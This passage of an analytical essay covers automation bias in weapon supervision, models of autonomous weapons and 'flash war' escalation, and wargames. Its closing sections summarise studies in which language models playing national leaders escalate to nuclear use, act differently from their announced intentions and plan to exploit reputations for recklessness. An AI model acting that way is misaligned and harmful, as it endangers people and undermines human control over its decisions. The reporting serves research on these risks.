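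The ranking made the students faster whether it was right or wrong, but it did not make them more accurate overall. Those with a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct one. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the students with the wrong ranking also had a harder problem, because they had an extra piece of information to take into account. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not prove the cause, but they decided that the next version should list the missiles able to reach the target without recommending one. That was a sensible precaution, since a missile costs about a million dollars and can kill people.

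*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

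People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

The results are better evidence of who takes a computer's advice than of who relies on it too much, because the main measure was whether participants changed their answers. The experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so a changed answer could be a mistake or a correction. Participants had also identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

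In a 2025 follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. These shares include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

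The cadets clearly did better, but the reason is less certain. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the comparison group, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. They also took the test three years later, by which time chatbots had made people familiar with AI's mistakes. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age and sex, but it cannot separate the effect of military training from that of the three-year gap.

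Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure may be inflated, because the trials seem to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, there would be about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers counted 1,592 trials. If confirming rounds were included, some people who were right and kept their answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

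In both surveys, people made their own judgement before they saw the advice. Operators of an automatic turret usually see the machine's label first, and may never form a separate opinion to compare with it. The surveys may therefore understate automation bias among these operators.

Checking also fails when every source is wrong, and even a conscientious person can then approve a wrong target. The evidence here is only one case, which Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat, although he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

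None of the experiments described here put trained weapon crews under anything like the strain Ramos faced 20 hours into a firefight. The participants were students, cadets, drivers and members of the public, and only five of the 129 driving studies used a real car. Stress might make a crew quicker or more alert, or it might make them cling to their first idea, as the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have done. The size of either effect is unknown, so safety calculations for a ship or an air defence battery should not use the percentages from these experiments directly.

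### When a veto costs more than it saves

Even a supervisor who catches some mistakes can make the overall result worse. Suppose a gun raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are false, and a hurried supervisor stops 30 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the true ones. That prevents 3 wrong shots but loses about 50 needed interceptions. Only about 6 per cent of the vetoes are correct, even though the supervisor is six times as likely to stop a false alarm as a true one, because there are 99 times as many true alarms.

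This supervisor prevents 3 wrong shots but loses 49.5 interceptions, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong shot is more than 16.5 times as bad as a missed interception. Over an empty sea, where a wrong shot only wastes ammunition, the ship would be safer without this supervisor.

If every false alarm were an airliner with 290 people aboard, like Iran Air Flight 655, three vetoes would save 870 lives. That would outweigh the lost interceptions unless each one led to more than about 17.6 deaths on average. A drone that gets through may kill nobody, but the two missiles that hit USS *Stark* killed 37 sailors, or 18.5 per missile. At that rate, the lost interceptions would lead to slightly more deaths than the vetoes prevented. If only one false alarm in ten were an airliner, the vetoes would save 87 lives on average, and the threshold would fall to about 1.8 deaths per lost interception.

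Giving the supervisor more time changes the result much more. In the second row of the table, the supervisor has time to check and stops 80 per cent of false alarms but only 0.5 per cent of true ones. In the third row, the supervisor is hurried again, but on a quiet patrol where most alarms are false. All the rates in the table are invented.

| Situation | Wrong shots prevented | Needed interceptions lost | Vetoes help if a wrong shot is at least |
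|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, 10 of 1,000 alarms false | 3 | about 50 | 16.5 times as bad as a missed interception |
| Time to check, 10 of 1,000 false | 8 | about 5 | 0.6 times as bad |
| Hurried, 900 of 1,000 false | 270 | 5 | 0.02 times as bad |

A mediocre supervisor is a liability in a heavy attack but very useful on a quiet patrol, so a navy that removes the supervisor's veto for wartime reasons should be able to restore it.

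The numbers are worse when a person must approve each shot, because the weapon doesn't fire if the answer comes late. If a third of answers miss the deadline, as in the 3-second example above, the gun fails to fire at about 330 real attacks.

### What might make supervisors better

Practice makes people faster, at least for a while. Drivers took over about a second sooner the second time, but they were usually repeating the task in the same session, whereas a gun's supervisor may go months between real alarms. The evidence that training improves judgement is weaker. The West Point comparison is encouraging but has too many other possible explanations. A better test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a group of crews on planted false alarms, then compare how many each half stopped. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends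 qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. Its comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits also found that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training alone is unlikely to be enough.

Displays could show a confidence figure for the machine's advice. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so paying attention to it did not help them. Paying attention to a real display would not help either if its confidence figures were wrong. If a turret shows "95 per cent" for its targets, they need to be hostile 95 per cent of the time where the army uses it, not just on the test range.

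Another option is to show the facts without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice helped them, but pilots who received wrong advice did worse than those who had no aid. The researchers who ran the experiment advised against recommendations unless the aid was perfectly reliable. The drawback is that people take longer to decide, as the Tomahawk students did without the ranking. That delay is acceptable for redirecting a cruise missile with minutes to spare, but probably not for a gun with 5 seconds left.

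Giving each person fewer weapons to supervise should help because each alarm would get more attention. However, none of these experiments varied the number of weapons, so their results don't show whether one operator can manage two turrets or ten. The driving studies offer only indirect support. Drivers busy with a handheld device took more than a second longer to take control. An army could measure the effect directly by sending the same mix of real and false targets to operators supervising different numbers of guns.

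Commanders can also set limits before an attack, when they have time to think and to consult people who know the airspace. They might forbid the gun to fire above a certain height or into an airliner's usual route. Suppose such a limit blocks 5 of the 10 false alarms in the example and 5 of the 990 true ones. It would block more false alarms and fewer true ones than the hurried supervisor, and fatigue would not affect it. But an enemy who discovers the limit can exploit it, and people can choose limits badly even when they have time, as they did with the Patriot criteria that matched a descending Tornado.

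## Strategic theory: when speed wins and when it spreads a fight

An army that gives up human approval to save a few seconds has to consider that its enemy can buy fast weapons too. Some theorists argue that the faster side wins, while others argue that two fast sides can end up in a fight neither wanted. No two armies have yet fought each other mainly with weapons that fire by themselves, so both arguments rest on reasoning, analogies and simple models.

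### Boyd's cycle, hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Boyd, the colonel who devised the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, began with air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent so that the pilot could make an attacker overshoot. In the briefings collected in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he extended the idea to war in general. He argued that to win, an army should work at a faster tempo than its enemy or, better still, get inside the enemy's cycle. If one side completes a cycle in four seconds and the other needs six, the slower side always acts on outdated information, because the faster side has already changed the situation. Boyd expected this to confuse the enemy until its organisation collapsed. His examples include the German attack on France in 1940 and the American F-86 fighter's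 record against the MiG-15 in Korea.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the idea to its limit with "hyperwar", a kind of conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from Boyd's cycle (quoted by the American Security Project) and responses become nearly instantaneous. Their article portrayed such a war through a series of vivid scenes, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). These scenes are not evidence that the faster side would win, and Husain's company had a commercial interest in the idea. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain kept the prediction but also wanted the United States to adopt safer and more explainable systems. The Korbel School's *On War and Hyperwar* criticizes discussion of future war for too often being speculation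 inspired by science fiction.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reports that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect a similar turning point, a battlefield "singularity" after which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would keep the final authority but take no part in individual decisions. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI, and quotes a Chinese warning that AI is not "all powerful".

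Part of the Chinese enthusiasm came from the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which led PLA strategists to conclude that machines could play an important part in military decisions. But Go is a poor model of a fast war. Both players see the whole board, and neither can disguise a stone. They also take turns, so moving half a second sooner gives no advantage.

American and Chinese writers agree on much of this, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they partly share a source. Kania found that the PLA's early thinking drew heavily on American programmes. It is also hard to tell how much the PLA has acted on these ideas. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far it has integrated AI into its forces.

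### When a fraction of a second decides a duel

Suppose two gunners see each other at the same moment and the first accurate shot wins. If, to use invented figures, one gunner always fires after 1 second and the other after 1.2 seconds, the faster one always wins. A lead of a hundredth of a second would give the same result.

In practice, reaction times vary. If each gunner's time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, a gunner who is faster by 0.2 seconds on average wins 68 per cent of duels, and one who is faster by 1 second wins 99 per cent, so any further speed adds almost nothing.

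The bullet also needs time to arrive. At 700 metres a second, it covers 50 metres in 0.07 seconds, so it hits a gunner who is 0.2 seconds slower before he can fire. From 600 metres it takes 0.86 seconds, so the same gunner still gets his shot off, and both may die. To escape a return shot, the faster gunner needs a lead longer than the bullet's flight time. For two ships firing missiles at each other from 30 kilometres away, the lead would have to be about 38 seconds, even if the missiles flew at 800 metres a second.

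Speed also matters less when shots often miss. Suppose the gunners take turns, starting with the faster one, and each shot hits with probability *p*. The faster gunner wins immediately with probability *p*. If both miss, which has probability (1 − *p*)², the duel starts again. His overall chance of winning, *W*, is therefore

*W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)² × *W*, which gives *W* = 1 / (2 − *p*).

| Situation | Chance that a shot hits | Chance that the faster gunner wins |
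|---|---|---|
| Close range, perfect aim | 100% | 100% |
| Close range, good aim | 80% | 83% |
| Both behind partial cover | 30% | 59% |
| Good aim, but each has four identical decoys | 16% | 54% |
| Very long range | 5% | 51% |

If neither gunner had an advantage, each would win half the time. Shooting first raises that chance by about 33 percentage points at close range with good aim, but by only about one point at very long range.

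A gunner who hurries may also aim worse. If he shoots first but hits with 40 per cent of his shots, while his slower opponent hits with 80 per cent, he wins 45 per cent of duels.

A head start also counts for less when there are many shooters. Suppose ten turrets face ten others, and each destroys an opponent every five seconds on average. A half-second head start destroys one enemy turret before the rest fire back, so one spare turret would cancel it out. Firing faster throughout the fight helps more. In the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's model of a fight where every shooter can aim at every opponent, a side's strength is its rate of effective fire multiplied by the square of its numbers. Ten turrets firing at twice the normal rate have a strength of 2 × 10², or 200, while fifteen ordinary turrets have a strength of 15², or 225. The number of weapons would therefore still matter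 a great deal, even though autonomous weapons may make the size of human forces less critical, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* predicts.

Interception differs from a duel because the incoming missile does not shoot back. The gun only has to stop the missile before it reaches the ship. If the gun is a tenth of a second too late, the ship is hit, but once it is fast enough, extra speed helps only by allowing another attempt.

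### What raw speed leaves out

Boyd did not think speed was enough. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a posthumous edition of a briefing from the 1980s, he called orientation the most important part of the cycle because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the picture of the world through which people interpret events, which comes from their culture, experience and what is happening around them. He complained that the American military had responded to failures such as the evacuation of Saigon by asking for more sensors, computers and "fusion centers". He warned that acting rapidly without a shared understanding leads to confusion and finally to chaos.

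One of his examples is General Gavish, an Israeli commander in the war of June 1967, who spent most of his time visiting his units. He also listened in on their radio traffic, and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. A faster data link would only have brought him the false impression sooner. The crew of the *Vincennes* had much the same problem, because they believed they were facing a diving fighter even though the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right.

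*Speed versus Quickness*, published on Slightly East of New, a website that hosts Boyd's briefings, describes an imaginary contest in which one side has the faster decision cycle but the other can follow how its opponent understands the situation. The slower side then controls the pace of the fight and keeps the initiative. The example is artificial because it simply assumes that the slower side has better orientation, but decoys and false signals could give a real enemy a similar advantage. An enemy who knows what makes an automatic gun fire can choose when it fires, and a faster gun would only react to his false signals sooner.

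White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks the American military is losing sight of this. He argues that fast weapons reduce Boyd's cycle to two steps, "predict" and "act", in which the machine acts once its confidence passes a threshold people set beforehand. He counts the Phalanx and Aegis as early examples. The machine may forecast what an object will do without understanding why. White also writes that software can combine observing and orienting into one near-instant step of recognition. A reader commenting on the article objected that combining sensor data only improves observation, and that the machine may be skipping orientation altogether. The objection seems right, at least about guns, because combining radar and infrared readings locates an aircraft more precisely but does not reveal why it is there.

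Boyd's theory is also about defeating an enemy, which is not always what a government wants. He wanted to confuse the other side until it began to "over and under react". This is useful in an all-out war, but in a border crisis between nuclear powers, both governments should fear an enemy who overreacts.

### The fear of shooting second

In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) called "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

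Simple arithmetic shows how speed can make this worse. Let *F* be what a country loses in a war if it strikes first, and *S* what it loses if the enemy does. If the country thinks that the enemy will attack with probability *q*, waiting costs it *q* × *S* on average and striking costs it *F*. Striking is then the cheaper choice when

*q* > *F* / *S*.

If *F* is 60 and *S* is 100, the country gains by striking only if it is more than 60 per cent sure of an attack. Suppose fast weapons let whoever strikes first destroy most of the other side's forces before they can respond, which reduces *F* to 20. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent, so a false alarm that raises *q* from 5 to 30 per cent would justify a strike that it would not have justified before. The enemy can do the same calculation and also has more reason to strike, which raises *q* again. These numbers are illustrative, and real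 governments care about much more than the expected loss.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They were especially worried about two swarms close to each other in a crisis. Each would have to react almost at once or risk destruction, and nobody could test in advance how they would interact, because neither side would share its software. Even after testing its own turret thousands of times, an army could only guess how it would behave against an enemy turret running secret software.

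*When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) treats the speed of such weapons and the loss of human control over them as separate sources of risk. A country that expects to lose quickly may strike early or hand more decisions to machines. But commanders dislike weapons they cannot control, which is a reason to expect them to hold back.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that competition will erode this caution. He told 80,000 Hours that Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had asked what the United States should do if its rivals used "Terminators" that made worse decisions, but made them faster. The question implies that fast, bad decisions beat slower, good ones. That can be true at close range, but the hurried gunner in the duel lost more often than he won. In many kinds of fight, an army would be wrong to accept worse decisions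 to match a rival's speed.

But armies may copy a rival anyway, because they cannot see how good its weapons are. Klare reports that Scharre thought the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons was the assumption that others might do so, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Scharre warns of an arms race in speed, but he does not think military spending on AI in general amounts to an arms race. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he cited estimates that the US military was spending about 1 per cent of its budget on AI.

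Scharre's best-known worry is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. He takes the idea from sudden crashes in financial markets, but points out that war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading. He also doubts that a machine could follow orders that soldiers often get, such as to defend themselves but not start a war. White describes a similar danger, in which a sensor fault leads one side's machine to strike first and the other side's machine to respond. But Scharre says that war at superhuman speed may be decades away, and neither he nor White estimates how likely a flash war is.

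### A chain of automatic shots

A simple model can estimate the chance of a false engagement that might start a flash war. Suppose an army keeps 1,000 automatic weapons on a border for 30 days, and each makes, on average, one false engagement per 100,000 days of operation. At this invented rate, a single weapon would make one mistake about every 274 years. But the 1,000 weapons would together operate for 30,000 days, so the expected number of false engagements is 0.3. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.3), or about 26 per cent.

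What happens next depends on how many further shots each shot provokes on average. If the number is 0.8, the first shot leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The whole chain averages 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5 shots. If the number is above 1, the expected total keeps growing. The table assumes half a second between a shot and the reply.

| Further shots provoked by each shot | Expected total after 5 s | Expected total after 10 s | Expected final total |
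|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 32 | 225 | No limit |

In the last row, a supervisor who needs 3 seconds to intervene could still help, but one who needs 10 seconds would be far too late. Going from 0.8 to 1.2 makes more difference than any plausible improvement in the supervisor's reactions.

Most chains would be much shorter than the average of 32 shots. If the number of replies to each shot varies at random around 1.2 (a Poisson distribution), about 69 per cent of chains die out and the other 31 per cent run away. Combined with the rate of false engagements, this gives about a 9 per cent chance of a runaway chain in 30 days, rising to about 68 per cent over twelve 30-day periods. Even a quiet half-year would therefore give an army little evidence that its border is safe.

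The model also assumes that false engagements are independent. A low sun or a faulty software update could affect many weapons at once, so mistakes would cluster and several chains could start on the same day. The model also counts every false engagement as the start of a possible chain. If only one in ten happened where the other side's weapons could detect it and reply, the 26 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent.

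The model's most important assumption is that the other side also answers automatically. If it does not, the exchange grows only when the product of the two sides' response rates is above 1. When each side fires 1.2 shots for every shot it receives, a full round trip multiplies the shooting by 1.44. If one side requires human approval and its operators cut its replies to 0.6, the product is 0.72 and the chain averages about 6 shots. A single cautious army can therefore prevent a runaway exchange, even if its neighbour's weapons are fully automatic. This puts its soldiers at risk, because their reply comes late if the attack is real.

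The weapons with the best service records do not fit the model well. The Phalanx and C-RAM mostly fire at incoming munitions, so they do not hit the other side's soldiers or give its gunners a reason to fire back. A chain needs weapons that return fire or strike first, and the known systems for return fire still need a person to act before they shoot. For today's automatic defences, the number of shots provoked may well be close to zero. The model is a better guide to what could go wrong if armies on both sides of a border automated return fire.

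### Would the shooting become a war?

Supporters of fast weapons can reply that good interception makes a first strike less tempting. In the earlier calculation, interceptors that reduce the damage from an enemy's first strike from 100 to 75 raise the threshold for striking first from 60 to 80 per cent. A government that trusts its defences can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. This is probably the best argument that speed can be stabilising, and it applies well to a ship or a base that only protects itself.

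The argument is weaker for a country that also has powerful offensive weapons. Its interceptors would work even better against the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack. If they reduced the harm the country would suffer by striking first from 60 to 15, the threshold would fall to 15/75, or 20 per cent. The country might not plan to strike first, but its neighbour could not be sure of that.

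Another reply is that a local exchange does not have to become a war. Neither the attack on the *Stark* nor the shooting down of the Iranian airliner led to a full-scale war between the countries involved. Iraq called its attack a mistake, and the United States accepted this. Governments often have good reasons to let an incident pass, and writers on flash war tend to say little about how an incident would escalate. But in neither incident did automatic weapons on both sides fire at each other, and the leaders had days to think. The two cases are mildly reassuring about single mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about an exchange in which hundreds of weapons on both sides have fired before anyone contacts the other side.

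Leaders also control the reinforcements. If each shot triggered 1.2 more, the model would predict about 8,800 shots after 20 seconds, but border turrets would soon run out of ammunition or of targets within range. The fight could then continue only if someone ordered more forces forward, which makes a flash war much more limited than the phrase suggests. A hotline cannot stop a five-second exchange, but it can help to stop the fighting that might follow, so Scharre's remark about timeouts is too pessimistic about this later stage.

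The leaders would have to decide with poor information, though. The weapon that made the first mistake would have recorded a valid target, and every weapon after it would have recorded incoming fire. Each government could then have data showing that the other side started the fight. Politics might also make it hard to back down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which leaders program strict "red lines" into their drone fleets to show toughness, then hesitate to stop the drones from fighting because it would look weak. The story is fiction rather than evidence, and it ends with the death of almost everyone, a far more extreme outcome than a clash between a few border turrets. But the leaders' hesitation is believable, because leaders have feared looking weak in many ordinary crises.

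White suggests that a machine should default to restraint when uncertain, and that commanders should demand near-certainty before it fires in a murky crisis, though they could accept less in a fast defensive battle. This would reduce false engagements and replies. But a confidence limit is only a software setting, which commanders can change overnight. Neighbours cannot see it, so it does little to calm the fear that Schelling described.

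The last counterargument is that travel time sets the pace of many conflicts. If each exchange takes 100 seconds because a missile has to fly 30 kilometres, the ten rounds that took 5 seconds in the model take almost 17 minutes, which is long enough for an officer to order a halt. Troops and ships move even more slowly. But this only holds if each side waits for the missile to land before responding. A system that responds when it detects a launch can fire back within seconds, so both sides' missiles may be in the air before the first one lands. Lasers and guns at close range also involve hardly any travel time.

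Long missile flight times can help a great deal when a person uses them well. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to respond. As Scharre tells it, Petrov knew that new equipment often failed, and he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He still put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50, but he reported a malfunction, and he was right. He used knowledge that was not built into the warning system, which is close to what Boyd meant by orientation.

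Scharre uses the case to warn against automating such decisions, but he also accepts that automation could help if it detected attacks sooner and more reliably. Unlike firing without approval, faster detection leaves the decision to people and gives them more time to make it. On a smaller scale, the infrared sensor Ousborne proposed for ships could give a crew time to approve a shot instead of only time to veto it.

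## Wargames, simulations and market crashes as indirect evidence of escalation

No public source documents opposing automatic weapons firing at each other in an escalating exchange. Parts of such an exchange have occurred in separate incidents. A Phalanx gun fired at a friendly ship's decoy in 1991, and two Patriot batteries reported the same kind of false target in 2003, but no enemy weapon responded in either case. Ukraine's turrets shoot at drones rather than at Russian turrets.

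The lack of cases is only weak reassurance. If something has not happened in *n* independent opportunities, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its chance per opportunity is below about 3/*n*. If a thousand tense days passed without a runaway exchange on borders where both sides had automatic return fire, we could put the chance below about 0.3 per cent a day. The public record contains hardly any such days, so we cannot use it to set a useful limit.

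People who expect these weapons to escalate conflicts also lack real cases. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, a report by the American research centre CNA said automated systems were likely to cause escalation, but based this largely on concepts rather than real examples. The remaining evidence comes from wargames played by people or software, and from financial markets, where machines react to each other in milliseconds.

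### A wargame in which speed caused escalation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the American research organisation RAND, comes closest to testing with opposing forces whether faster weapons cause escalation. Its researchers ran a wargame in which people played commanders and leaders in a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

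The players could set how autonomous their systems were, and they used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. A government that lets a machine decide whether to respond is telling its enemy that an attack will draw a response even if its leaders lose their nerve. But the same setting stops the leaders from ignoring an accident. In the chain model from the previous section, a change of setting meant as a warning could raise the number of replies to each shot enough to turn a short exchange into a runaway one.

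RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. One game can't show how often escalation would happen, or whether other players would have avoided it. A game also has no working weapons, so people must decide how fast the simulated weapons react and what triggers them. If the rules make a weapon fire back at once, any escalation that results partly reflects those rules. The game is better evidence about the players, who chose to give their machines more freedom in a crisis.

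RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) applies the flash-war argument to the United States and Russia. It should not count as a second piece of evidence, because it contains reasoning rather than new data, and its author, Burgess Laird, also worked on the wargame report.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later game with an even more relevant setting. Two American research institutions, CNAS and Hoover, ran an exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both it and China deploy large numbers of uncrewed boats, mini-submarines and aircraft. The exercise examined possible safety rules for these machines. The article reports that the experts supported such rules, but it doesn't report how often the crisis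 escalated.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

How leaders react to the first losses also matters, because only leaders can turn a clash into a war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

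The second incident might have provoked more anger simply because it came second. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tried to isolate the effect of the crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams acting as American planning staffs. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. In four randomly chosen teams' version, the United States lost a Predator drone, and in the other three teams' version it lost a crewed aircraft and the four people in it. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

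None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Even if half of all drone teams would normally choose a strike, all four would avoid it about 6 per cent of the time.

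The games also changed two things at once, because losing the crewed aircraft meant four deaths. To address this, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers wanted a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

The teams' discussions suggest why. Those that had lost a drone joked about it, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One threatened to strike if it lost another drone. Lin-Greenberg expects this patience to have limits, particularly if a country loses many drones.

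This is encouraging for a border where unmanned turrets destroy only each other, because leaders who lose only machinery may let the matter rest. But the restraint in these games came from people who had half an hour to talk. A weapon that automatically returned fire at Katunia's missile launcher within seconds would have made the kind of strike that none of the drone teams chose, and it might have killed the launcher's crew, giving Katunia deaths of its own to respond to.

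Losses that matter less also invite more attacks. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. Vercesi (2026) reports that Lin-Greenberg now describes two opposing effects in *The Remote Revolution*: drones make each incident easier to contain but also create a moral hazard. As an invented example, if each incident with a crewed aircraft has a 4 per cent chance of leading to war and each drone incident has a 1 per cent chance, drones make war less likely only if they cause fewer than four times as many incidents as crewed aircraft would.

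RAND's finding that crewed systems may be better for deterrence fits this pattern. An enemy who thinks nobody will fight over a drone has less reason to avoid attacking it.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run far more simulated crises if software plays all the parts. Since 2024, several groups have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, as national leaders or their advisers. In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others (2024), agents based on five off-the-shelf models acted in conflict scenarios without human oversight. The researchers' policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the agents escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

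It also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

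| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline on escalation from the effect of the different scenarios. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think, so the pressure on them came from being about to lose.

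The random accidents in these games are more relevant to automatic weapons. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated its choice, which was already a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. The models did not always try to calm things down after their own accidents, and in some games they planned to exploit the resulting reputation for recklessness.

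### How much the set-up matters

Other study designs produce much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models. They varied the country in charge and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

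Part of the gap comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 79 per cent for the Gemini model in his games. This calculation can't explain the whole gap, because the two Gemini models were different versions and each move in a real game also depends on the one before.

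The goals that researchers give the AI players may explain more of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by AI. At first the players chose their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. They say Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but in his main results 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations.

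The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of a dispute over a fictional resource and let each make one decision, in round ten, changing only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

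Repeating a question often produces different answers. In the escalation part of the benchmark, all five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. League and Dawson point out that more runs give a better average but don't remove a bias that all the runs share. In their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, so the model was probably reproducing history instead of responding to the simulated situation.

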